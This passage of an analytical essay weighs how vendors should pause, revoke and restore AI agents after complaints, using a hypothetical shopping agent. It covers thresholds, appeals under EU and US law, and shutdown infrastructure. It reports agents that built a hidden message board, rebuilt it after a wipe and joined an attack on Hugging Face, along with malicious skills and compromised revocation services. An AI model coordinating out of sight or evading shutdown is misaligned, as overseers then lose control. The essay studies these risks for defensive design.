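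A no-contact rule needs little evidence because the shop could itself block the agent. But it would not have helped the gym member, who needed a limit on what the agent could do in the gym's booking system.

Saving the state of each order reduces the one-off damage of a pause. If this cut the loss from ruined orders from $600 to $100, the threshold for a one-hour halt would fall from 0.44 to 0.23. Saving state cannot preserve everything, since prices change and shop logins expire.

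Closing an account is often only partly reversible. Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, a guide for ClawHub's moderators, explains that banning a user cancels their access tokens and hides all their skills. Lifting the ban restores the skills it hid but not the tokens, so the publisher must create new ones and update whatever used them.

In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage narrow and wide halts do. They built a system that records which agent has read which data. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the system finds the agents that used it and blocks the harmful actions that could follow. They compared this system with the controls in Google's Agent2Agent software on 42 test runs in which one agent had produced faulty data.

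| Response to the alert | Runs with no harmful action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock, pausing everything the faulty data reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, blocking only selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output and then acted on it. Stopping a single Quillcart instance could fail the same way if it had already sent a wrong price list to the others.

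Every alert in this comparison was true, and the researchers told the system where the fault had started. So the results show how to limit the side effects of a justified halt, but not how to avoid an unjustified one. If the vendor entered the retailer's false accusation as the starting point, the system would trace and block an innocent agent's work just as efficiently. The system also needs software on the operator's machines that handles every message and action, so Quillcart would have to install it before any complaint arrived.

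The selective method can also miss some errors. In a smart-home test, a faulty schedule had already entered an assistant's memory when the alert came. Airlock withdrew only the assistant's permission to switch lamps, which prevented every wrong lamp command, but the assistant still gave about 33 wrong answers per run. Airlock did not block them because the researchers had classified answers as harmless beforehand. The broader pause stopped those answers too. Similarly, withdrawing Quillcart's payment permission would not stop its agent from sending abusive emails.

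### When a hold should lapse

As a review continues to find nothing, the vendor should gradually lower its estimate of p, the probability that the complaint is true. Suppose that each hour of checking has a 50% chance of confirming a true complaint and never confirms a false one. Every hour without confirmation then halves the odds that the complaint is true. If p starts at 0.51, it falls to 0.34 after one hour, 0.20 after two and 0.11 after three, which is below the 0.17 threshold for a full halt. The narrow pause stops being worthwhile after the sixth hour.

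This works only if someone is checking the complaint. If it goes unread, p stays at 0.51 and the formula would keep the agent halted indefinitely. A hold should therefore end automatically unless a reviewer renews it and records a reason. The timer in the itch.io outage apparently worked the opposite way, and the site went down when nobody acted.

Automatic expiry of a pause also hurts people when the vendor is slow to review a true complaint, because the harmful agent resumes work in the meantime. The vendor can limit the damage by replacing the expired pause with a rate limit instead of lifting every restriction at once.

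An attacker can also file a new complaint whenever a hold expires. Even the $20 pause would cost Quillcart $480 a day if it never ended. The vendor could cap the total time an agent spends on unconfirmed holds, for example at 24 hours a month, and require new evidence after that. The cap would make it harder to stop a harmful operator who survived the first review, so it should not apply when a complaint includes something the vendor can check.

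### Automatic rules that count reports

Some channels act once they have received a certain number of reports, without estimating p. Under its earlier rules, ClawHub apparently hid a skill after more than three reports. OpenClaw Lab's copy of those rules required a publisher's GitHub account to be at least a week old, but mentioned no minimum age for reporters' accounts.

In the current procedure, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, reports go into a queue, where a moderator confirms or dismisses each one and must write a note explaining the decision. The moderator can also hide the skill at that point. The system still counts the reports about each skill, but the documentation doesn't describe any action that the count triggers.

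ClawHub still automates some action against accounts. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it checks daily for signs that a publisher is abusing the service, and strong enough signs can trigger an automatic warning with a deadline. If the next eligible check after the deadline still finds them, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. Weaker signs do not lead to automatic action. The deadline gives an honest publisher time to fix a problem, and a single day's burst of bad signals isn't enough for automatic action against the account. The documentation does not list the signs. If they include user reports, a patient attacker could keep reporting until the deadline has passed.

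A rule that waits for four reports will almost never halt an innocent agent if the reporters are independent. Suppose a harmful agent has four victims who each have a 50% chance of reporting it, and an innocent agent has four users who each have a 1% chance of doing so by mistake. All four will report about 6% of harmful agents, but only one innocent agent in 100 million. If 2% of agents are harmful, an agent with four reports has a greater than 99.99% chance of being harmful.

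This result no longer holds if one attacker can report from four accounts. If attackers file four reports against each of 20% of innocent agents, p falls to 0.006, well below the 0.05 for a single report in the earlier example, because honest victims often don't report while an attacker always sends all four. Waiting for more reports can therefore make a rule less accurate under attack.

A fixed report threshold also penalises popular products. If one user in 10,000 reports a skill by mistake, a harmless skill with 100,000 users can expect ten mistaken reports and has a 99% chance of receiving at least four. A skill that steals from its only three users will never reach four. Downloads on ClawHub are uneven enough for this to matter. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10% of skills received almost 47% of downloads. About 78% of listings had no stars or comments,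 so there is little sign that the public has examined most of them.

Requiring a second opinion from an automated scanner doesn't help much either. The three scanners that Xiong and Zhang studied disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. In a smaller sample that experts examined, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that deserved human review.

Another scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, raises far more alarms. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that it advises against installing up to 45.8% of the skills analysed. If only 2% of skills were harmful, at least 44% of the harmless ones would be flagged. Even if the scanner caught every harmful skill, a flag would raise a p of 0.05 to only about 0.10, still too low for a full halt. An attacker could also pick a target that the scanner had already flagged, and the flag would then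 add no evidence.

Automatic rules are therefore best suited to temporary measures that cause little disruption. A vendor could rate-limit Quillcart after a certain number of complaints, adjusted for how many customers it has, and leave anything more drastic to a reviewer.

### Damage to dependent agents

One agent often authorises another to do part of its work, so a halt can spread to agents that nobody complained about. Imagine that a customer uses two apps that share a payment service:

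- The customer authorises Quillcart's agent (A) and a recipe-planning agent (B).
- A and B each authorise a shared payment agent (C).
- C authorises an agent that files receipts (D).

The retailer persuades the payment company to stop accepting work from Quillcart, which removes the link from A to C. A simple system would revoke C and everything below it, so the recipe app could no longer take payments either.

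Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose withdrawing authority from an agent only if no chain of valid permissions still leads to it. If G is the network of permissions and e the withdrawn link, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of permissions connects to the original source, in this case the customer. Before the change, the customer can reach A, B, C and D. Afterwards, the customer can still reach C and D through B. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves nothing, so no agent loses authority. C and D keep working for the recipe app.

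If the link from B to C is also withdrawn, the customer can reach only A and B, so C and D must stop. A system that checked each withdrawal separately against the original network would miss this, because neither withdrawal alone cuts off C. In random networks where agents had several sources of authority, Liu and colleagues found that checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

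They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and simulated 1,960 single withdrawals. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link was correct in only 36% of them. They selected 320 cases because a shared agent had another valid source of authority. In those cases, this method always stopped the shared agent, and VERA never did.

The opposite error occurred when a company revoked only the agents it could see, which missed agents in all 880 cases where authority crossed into another company's system. These were controlled workflows, each repeated 20 times, so the results show that both errors can easily happen but not how common they are in practice.

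VERA's rule assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If the payment agent needed approval from both the app and the customer's bank, it should stop when either withdrew approval, and the formula would have to change. The rule also applies only to complaints about one relationship, not to complaints about the shared agent's own conduct. If the payment agent were stealing card numbers, the payment company should stop it however many apps still trusted it.

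Shared agents are tempting targets because one false report can disrupt many businesses. If 50 operators the size of Quillcart depended on the payment agent, stopping it would cost $10,000 an hour. The threshold would be 0.91 if the alleged harm were $1,000 an hour. Withdrawing only Quillcart's link would keep the loss at $200 an hour and the threshold at 0.17.

### Work already in progress

Halting an agent doesn't necessarily stop actions it has already started. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that in all six, an action already under way could still complete after someone cancelled the run.

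The same problem arises when work has moved to another company's system. Suppose Quillcart's agent has reserved forty kettles and the shop will charge the customer at midnight. At six o'clock, Quillcart cancels the task and revokes the agent's access token, and the program exits. To Quillcart, the agent appears to have stopped, but the shop still has the order in its queue and charges the customer.

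Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a stricter procedure in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. The controller first retires the authority behind the work, so nobody can create new tasks under it. Each service that could still carry out an action then installs a barrier that rejects anything relying on the retired authority, and confirms what it had accepted before the barrier went up. In the kettle case, the shop would refuse the midnight charge.

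Zhu and Wang tested this with a program on one computer. In two runs, the software accepted a cancellation but still let a late action through. Retiring the authority without a barrier also let the action through. In the two runs that retired the authority and used a barrier, the barrier rejected the action. The tests used simulated actions and no outside services, so the procedure's value depends on whether real shops and payment companies would install such barriers.

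Their system reports a shutdown as complete only if every service has supplied the necessary evidence. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller waits. An operator should apply the same standard before telling a victim that the agent has stopped.

The procedure also covers a gap in VERA's rule. Under VERA, the payment agent may keep working because the recipe app still authorises it, but it could also finish Quillcart's old orders. Zhu and Wang allow shared work to continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another valid source of authority, so an order that only Quillcart's agent had authorised could not continue under the recipe app's permission.

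Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause harm. Suppose the agent reserves an item at two shops, compares the final prices and cancels the more expensive reservation. A pause before the cancellation would leave the customer paying for both. Quillcart could avoid this with a pause that blocks new purchases but still allows cancellations and refunds. If an agent has no such mode, the vendor should include these losses in L, and halting the agent will require stronger evidence.

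### The case for halting first

These points favour caution about wide halts, but delay also harms people, such as someone whose card the agent keeps charging. With a p of 0.51, letting the agent run during a full day of checking would allow an average of about $12,100 in harm, while halting it for that day would cost innocent parties an average of about $2,400.

Some harm also happens too fast for any review. In Zhan and colleagues' smart-home test, the first harmful command that could still be stopped came 7.6 seconds after the alert. According to *ClawdPwned*, someone who publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub can, among other things, collect credit card numbers and steal cryptocurrency wallet credentials. If an agent could empty wallets holding $500,000 in an hour, and halting an innocent agent cost $200, the threshold for a halt would be 0.0004. Even the four fake reports, with a p of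 0.006, would justify a halt.

Narrow halts can also leave much of a serious threat in place. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a ClawHub publisher who had put malicious code in most of their skills. Hiding only the reported skill would have left the others available. Some malicious skills from elsewhere installed scheduled jobs that kept contacting the attackers even after the user had removed the skill. Once a moderator has confirmed that one skill is malicious, the publisher's other skills are likely enough to be harmful to justify holding the whole account.

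The Hugging Face incident is the strongest recent argument for acting early. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents using a shared software repository as a message board, but staff did not recognise how serious this was and let the run continue. They later halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but this did not prevent new agents from replacing the old ones. Within two days, the new agents had built another board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

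*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a responsible director could not deploy an agent without a way to revoke its authority, because courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. It also mentions a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The precaution the paper describes is having the power to stop an agent, which is different from using that power on every complaint.

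The main weakness of halting first is that it relies on the reporter's description of the harm. If a vendor stops any agent accused of stealing from wallets, the retailer will accuse Quillcart's agent of it. The vendor should therefore base H on what the agent can do. Quillcart's agent can place 20 orders an hour of up to $50 each. If Quillcart has registered those limits with the vendor and software outside the model enforces them, the agent's orders cannot waste more than $1,000 an hour, whatever the retailer alleges.

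An agent that holds customers' wallet keys or runs code on their computers has no such ceiling. Pausing one immediately on a weak report is reasonable if a reviewer looks at the case within the hour. Its operator can prepare by making the agent easy to pause and resume, and by keeping logs that a reviewer could use to clear it quickly.

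## Notice, appeal and restoration

Quillcart can use its logs to clear its agent only if someone tells the company what the agent is accused of doing. Suppose the vendor pauses the agent because the retailer has sent doctored logs that show the agent guessing passwords overnight. Quillcart notices within minutes, when orders stop, but if the vendor's email mentions only "abuse", Quillcart's staff cannot tell whether to look for a stolen key, a faulty instance or a false report.

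### What the operator needs to know

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a host that removes a user's material or suspends their account to explain why, no later than when the restriction begins. The host must describe the restriction, the facts it relied on and the law or contract term it applied. It must also disclose whether a complaint prompted the decision, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can appeal. It names the complainant only "where strictly necessary".

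US copyright law requires much less. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a host that removes material in response to a takedown notice must promptly tell the user it has done so. A host that removes material on its own initiative, because the infringement looked obvious, can keep its legal protection without telling the user.

Article 17 probably covers an agent marketplace, which publishes what its users upload. It is doubtful whether it covers a vendor that only answers calls to its model, but a vendor could copy the list. A useful notice to Quillcart would look like this:

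| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The measure and its end | All instances paused from 18:00 to 22:00, unless a reviewer renews the pause |
| The claim | 340 failed logins at one online shop between 01:10 and 03:40 on Tuesday |
| The evidence | The shop's log entries, with network addresses and user-agent strings |
| The reporter | The shop's owner, whose control of the site the vendor has checked; name withheld at the owner's request |
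| The rule | The clause in the vendor's terms that forbids unauthorised access |
| How to answer | The name and direct number of the reviewer on duty |

The times and addresses are the most useful part, since Quillcart can compare them with its own records.

Whether to disclose the reporter's name is harder to decide. If Quillcart knew that the complaint came from the retailer, it could explain that the two are rivals. But naming reporters would also expose an honest small shop to retaliation. The vendor can partly resolve this by asking reporters whether they compete with the operator and passing on the answer without the name. If a claim rests entirely on the word of a reporter who refuses to be named, the operator has little chance to rebut it, so the vendor should impose nothing broader than a rate limit.

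Withholding notice to avoid warning a criminal makes sense only while the agent is still running and the vendor is watching it. Once the vendor pauses the agent, the operator already knows that something is wrong, so silence mostly hurts innocent operators. The vendor can still hold back details that would reveal its methods, such as a code planted to trace the agent.

### Counter-notices and complaints

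The DMCA and the Digital Services Act give the affected user very different ways to object.

| | DMCA counter-notice | DSA internal complaint | DSA outside dispute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The user whose material the host removed | The affected user, or a reporter whose notice the platform refused | The same people |
| What it requires | A statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, with name, address, phone number and consent to a court's jurisdiction | Reasons, sent free of charge within at least six months | A description of the dispute, free or for a small fee |
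| Who decides | Nobody, unless the original sender sues | The platform's own qualified staff, not software alone | Independent experts certified by a national regulator |
| Time limit | Material returns after 10 to 14 business days | "Timely", with no number | 90 days, or 180 in complex cases |
| Result | The material returns unless the sender has sued | The platform must reverse an unfounded decision | A ruling that does not bind the platform |

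The limits for outside bodies come from CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a page from the Czech telecoms regulator.

The DMCA's approach takes little work for the host, which never has to decide who is right. A complainant who wants to keep the material offline has to risk going to court. The T-shirt sellers with invented names probably would not have done so. A large retailer with its own lawyers might, and an honest complainant who could not afford to sue would lose. The host also sends the complainant a copy of the counter-notice, which contains the user's address and phone number. A developer who runs an agent from home would have to give a harasser both to answer a false notice.

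The EU procedure produces a decision on the facts and covers the platform's own rules as well as the law. Covering those rules matters because an agent's misconduct would usually breach a vendor's terms rather than infringe a copyright. Stieffatre reports in Agence Europe that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. But the platform hears the first complaint against itself, and Article 19 exempts small companies from both the internal and the outside procedure unless they run a very large platform.

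### How often appeals succeed

Users who contest platforms' decisions often win. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cites European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million decisions with the platforms themselves over two years. The platforms reversed about 30%, or nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed.

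*Accounting for Trust and Safety* treats the 52% as evidence that platforms also reject good complaints. That is probably true, but the law lets users go to an outside body without complaining to the platform first, so some of the overturned decisions may never have been reviewed internally.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about six social media platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives newer and more detailed figures, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in that period, 12,400 of them within its scope, and it received nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first.

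| Decisions in which the Appeals Centre saw the content | Number | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content that the platform had left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content that the platform had removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All types | 2,907 | 59% |

In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of all its decisions, the platform did not supply the content and the user won by default. Counting these as successes would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but they are not findings that the platform was wrong.

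The 59% is also a poor guide for a wrongly halted operator, because most of the complaints behind it were that a platform had removed too little. Many came from organisations that collect hate speech and file in bulk. Three of them accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and won 68%. Individual users can file only if they know the procedure exists, and RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quotes the centre describing its own service as "Europe's best-kept-secret". Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) links the number of disputes to how prominently each platform mentions the service. People who file probably also have stronger cases than people who give up.

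Account suspensions are the closest parallel to a halted agent, and platforms also influence which of these cases get reviewed. Users sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions. More than 5,000 were in scope, but the centre could review fewer than 3% of those. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. If platforms supply content more readily when they expect to win, 35% is too low. The centre also does not handle disputes over impersonation, hacked accounts or copyright, which are three of the most likely subjects of a false report against an operator.

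Platforms may not carry out a favourable ruling. Appeals Centre Europe had issued more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. TikTok did report implementing a decision for a user in Romania who had challenged a suspension in March 2025. The centre received the disputed post in May and found no breach.

A vendor could adopt a firmer rule that ends a halt if the vendor does not produce evidence justifying the halt within a fixed time.

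### An experiment with an enforceable appeal

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested what happens when an outside body can enforce its rulings. They paired 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, with one student in each pair playing a host and the other a user, though the instructions called them only players A and B.

The host had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" stood for removing material and took from the user 4 of the 10 tokens that each player received per round, while "no" stood for leaving it up. Half of the mazes had solutions, so always answering "yes" would have been wrong half the time.

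The payments copied the position of a nervous host. Wrongly removing something cost the host nothing, whereas each wrong "no" added a 10% chance of losing all its earnings from five rounds. The user could pay 2 tokens to object, but the host learned of only a quarter of the objections. A user who accepted a removal kept 6 tokens. One who objected ended up with 8 if the host gave in and 4 otherwise, so even if every host that heard an objection gave in, the average would be

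0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5

Objecting was therefore not worthwhile. In the other version of the game, a user whose objection failed could spend 5 more tokens to take the case to a dispute body. If the user won, the host had to reverse its decision and pay the user 8 tokens, which left the user with 11. A user who lost ended with −1. This rewarded users who were sure the host was wrong. A user who was only guessing would end with at most 5.75 tokens on average by objecting, less than the 6 from doing nothing.

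| | No dispute body | Dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts' first decisions that were wrong | 42% | 37% |
| Removals that users contested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Host's average earnings per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| User's average earnings per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

Hosts wrongly removed less but wrongly kept more, and the small improvement in their first decisions was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from users, who went to the dispute body in 90 of 97 possible cases and won 58. The prospect of an appeal improved hosts' first decisions only on easy mazes, from 61% to 74% correct. An enforceable appeal might similarly make a vendor read the order log before halting an agent, but it would not help much when the log is ambiguous.

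Fiala and Husovec programmed the dispute body never to make a mistake. If it had been wrong in one case out of ten and nobody had behaved differently, the 75% would have fallen by less than two percentage points, though more users might then have filed weak appeals. The game also had no reporter, so nobody could file a false report, and a removal cost 4 tokens however long it lasted.

The experiment differs from the real system most in enforcement. The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Services Act would have made outside rulings binding, but the adopted law does not, so the experiment is evidence for a stronger procedure than the EU has. A platform that loses must still pay the dispute settlement body's fees, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

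### What waiting costs an agent

In the earlier example, stopping Quillcart when it was innocent cost $200 an hour. At that rate, the existing procedures would cost it far more than most small companies can afford.

| Procedure | Time until a decision or return | Quillcart's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer decides within the hour | 1 hour | $200 |
| A reviewer decides the next day | 24 hours | $4,800 |
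| DMCA counter-notice, earliest return | 14 days | $67,200 |
| Appeals Centre Europe, average decision | 65 days | $312,000 |
| Outside dispute body, ordinary limit | 90 days | $432,000 |

These sums do not include the $600 in half-finished orders or the customers who switch to another service. If the retailer sent a false copyright notice against Quillcart's website a week before a holiday and the host accepted it, the site would stay offline over the holiday even if Quillcart answered within minutes.

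The waiting periods give an honest copyright owner ten business days to go to court, and an outside body time to receive the platform's file. A vendor investigating one of its own accounts usually has no such reason to wait, because much of the evidence is already in its logs.

A fast review can reach the wrong decision. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analysed 27 appeals from an online shopping business, of which 19 succeeded. Reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps in the successful appeals and 2.0 in the others. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because confirming a decision takes less work than finding the mistake in it. A reviewer with a strict limit of a few minutes per case would tend to reject the appeals that most deserve to succeed. The vendor should set a deadline for ending the halt and let the review continue after the agent resumes under a tighter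 limit.

### Restoring an agent within hours

The operator and the vendor each need a person they can call at the other. Joe Thomas got his company's pages back after a senator's office became involved, and Press Gazette's first article returned quickly after its journalists contacted Google. Most operators have no such connections. Quillcart should register a phone number that somebody answers at night, and the vendor should name a reviewer who can lift the halt. The Digital Services Act already requires online services to offer users a contact that does not rely only on automated tools.

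If the response to the alleged harm can wait half an hour, the vendor should hear from Quillcart before pausing the whole agent. Meanwhile, the vendor can save its own logs and block new purchases, so a dishonest operator gains little from the warning. If the response cannot wait, the vendor should halt the agent first and start the review within the hour, preferably with a reviewer who did not impose the halt. The timed holds described earlier limit the damage if nobody reviews the case.

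The process could take an hour for the retailer's false complaint. The vendor pauses the agent at 18:00 and sends the notice at 18:10. Quillcart replies at 18:25 that the logged requests lack its signature. By 18:50 the reviewer has found only price comparisons in that night's sessions, and the agent resumes at 19:00.

Resuming takes more than lifting the block. Prices will have changed, so the agent should ask customers to confirm unfinished orders before completing them. The vendor must also keep any files and conversation history it stores for Quillcart until the appeal period ends. Cancelled credentials do not come back automatically, a problem ClawHub's guide for moderators describes with banned users' tokens. It is therefore better to suspend keys than to cancel them while a complaint is unproven.

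An attacker could also steal replacement keys by getting Quillcart halted, posing as its founder in the appeal and asking the vendor to send the keys to a new address. The vendor should send them only to a contact that Quillcart registered before the halt. It should also restore a disputed agent in stages, starting with price comparisons and then small orders, because some harmful operators will make convincing appeals too.

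The last step is to reach everyone who copied the block. The vendor may have alerted a marketplace, a payment company and an incident database, and each of them may have warned others. In the Amazon seller's case, even one company's decisions about the listing and the account did not match. Each alert should carry a case number so that a signed correction with the same number can cancel it. The vendor cannot find every copy, so a block based only on the vendor's alert should expire unless the vendor reconfirms it.

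### Recipients with an interest in the outcome

All of this assumes the vendor wants to get the decision right. A vendor that sells its own shopping agent would profit from Quillcart's closure and could present it as a safety measure.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) addresses the related question of who should decide whether a user may let an agent operate the user's existing account on a website. A website has good reasons to object, including fraud, overload and the privacy of other users, but blocking the agent can also protect the website's advertising income or its own assistant. Developers will hesitate to invest in agents if websites can always shut them out later, but they will have too little reason to prevent harm to others if websites can never refuse.

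One proposal would certify agents that meet published standards, such as clear permission from the user, reliable logs and respect for rate limits. A website could not turn away a certified agent merely for being automated. It could still suspend one for a documented breach, but an emergency suspension would need a time limit and a recorded technical reason. When the facts are in dispute or the fault is fixable, the agent's developer would get notice, a chance to correct the fault, an appeal and a way to regain the certificate.

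Zhang and Xu simulated a market resembling online shopping. Certification cut the value lost to poor incentives from 20.2% under website control to 9.6%, and it beat both alternatives in 13 of 14 variants of the model. They chose the model's numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a real market, so the result shows that the argument is consistent but doesn't show how large the benefit would be.

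Who issues the certificate matters as much as the rules. Websites know their own systems best but could set requirements that only their own assistants meet. Governments have less reason to favour one company but may be too slow to keep up with the technology. Where a website competes with the agents, Zhang and Xu lean towards having independent auditors issue certificates under public oversight. The retailer could then still block Quillcart for breaking a rate limit, but it would need records of the violation. The proposal would not stop a false report to Quillcart's vendor, although a certificate and an auditor's records would help Quillcart answer one.

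The same reasoning favours an outside reviewer for appeals against a vendor that competes with its customer. The vendor could agree in its contract to give the reviewer its logs and obey the ruling. This would avoid the two main weaknesses of the EU's dispute bodies. The reviewer would also need funding that doesn't bias it. RTÉ reports that one of the EU bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a grant from a trust linked to Meta, one of the companies it judges, and planned to fund itself from fees that platforms pay per case. EU rules forbid linking the members' pay to the outcome, but a fee per case still rewards a body for attracting disputes.

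### Compromised shutdown systems

Attackers can also take control of an honest vendor's systems. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) studies this risk in SAGA, a research system whose central service registers agents, enforces rules on which agents may contact each other, and revokes agents when their owners ask.

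An attacker inside that service can discard an owner's revocation request and still confirm it. Quillcart might try to revoke a faulty agent, receive a confirmation and never learn that the agent was still ordering kettles. The attacker can also cut off an agent that its owner wants to keep running. SAGA's agents need a supply of one-time keys, and if the service ignores an agent's requests to renew them, other agents can no longer reach it. Quillcart's agent would then be shut down without a report, a notice or a decision that Quillcart could appeal. Replacing the compromised part usually restores normal service, but it cannot undo what happened in the meantime. A corrupted registration might lock an owner out permanently, because SAGA allows each person only one registration.

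Laws and colleagues compared three defences by how much work the service could still handle.

| Defence | How it works | Share of normal capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Voting among copies | Several computers must agree on each request; 3f + 1 copies tolerate f compromised ones | About 1% |
| Monitoring | The cloud operator compares requests and replies with the database | About 95% |
| Auditing | Owners send test requests and check the results | About 85% |

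Voting prevents tampering, whereas monitoring and auditing only detect it afterwards. An auditor might register an agent, revoke it and then try to contact it. If the contact works, the service is not revoking agents properly. If an auditor runs m checks every δ seconds, the service misbehaves in a share α of cases and a check catches misbehaviour with probability q, the expected time to detection is

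δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m)

If a service cheats one time in ten, and four checks run every 15 seconds and never miss, they will catch it cheating in about 44 seconds on average.

The formula assumes that the attacker treats auditors like everyone else. An attacker who tampers only with Quillcart's requests would pass every test that other customers run, and α would be zero. Quillcart therefore has to test its own stop button, for example by revoking a spare instance every week and checking from outside that it has stopped. Monitoring examines all requests, so it would also catch a targeted attack, but only if the attacker cannot alter the logs.

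The 1% figure applies when every routine contact between agents goes through a vote. Requests to stop or restore an agent are rare, so a vendor could reserve voting for those. Voting among copies would still not protect Quillcart from a false report that an employee believed, because all the copies would correctly agree that an authorised employee had closed the account.

### Approval by several people

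For that, the approvers have to be people or organisations that judge the evidence separately. Suppose three reviewers would each wrongly approve closing an innocent account 10% of the time and rightly approve closing a harmful one 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the number of approvals required would have these effects:

| Approvals needed | Innocent accounts closed | Harmful accounts closed |
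|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 10% | 80% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51.2% |

Requiring two of three reviewers to agree improves on a single reviewer in both respects. Requiring all three lets almost half of the harmful operators stay and gives one biased or compromised reviewer a veto. The gain from extra reviewers disappears if all three read the same doctored logs and nobody asks for another source, so at least one should start from the vendor's own records instead of the complaint. Waiting for two people takes time, so the two-of-three rule suits account closures but not short pauses.

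### Public logs of shutdown requests

A recipient of shutdown requests can hide a pattern of bad decisions if it is accountable to no one else. The Lumen database limits this for copyright requests. Press Gazette, for example, used it to look up the notices against its articles. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) describes a study that used Lumen to find nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts and measured a 3.2% drop in their posting after a takedown request. The researchers did not examine what people stopped posting, so the drop may include infringing material as well as lawful speech.

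A similar log for agents would let outsiders see that one reporter had accused thirty rival services, or that a vendor never reversed a halt. It would also cause harm that copyright logs mostly don't. An entry reading "Quillcart, suspected password theft" could drive customers away even if the next line showed that the vendor had cleared the agent. The details could also identify a reporter who had asked for confidentiality, and an attacker might file a report just to get the accusation published.

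Delay and partial disclosure would reduce these risks. The vendor could wait until a case is closed, then publish the type of reporter, the kind of claim, the measure taken, how long it lasted and the outcome. It could replace names with codes that stay the same from case to case, and give vetted researchers the full file. The Digital Services Act already requires larger platforms to publish the number of complaints and reversals and the median time to a decision each year. Vendors could publish the same figures without identifying any customer.

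A biased or hacked recipient could leave embarrassing cases out of the log. To prevent this, the vendor should give the operator and the reporter a signed receipt with a case number as soon as it acts, and an outside organisation should hold the log. Quillcart could then publish its receipt to prove that the log was incomplete if its case number never appeared there.
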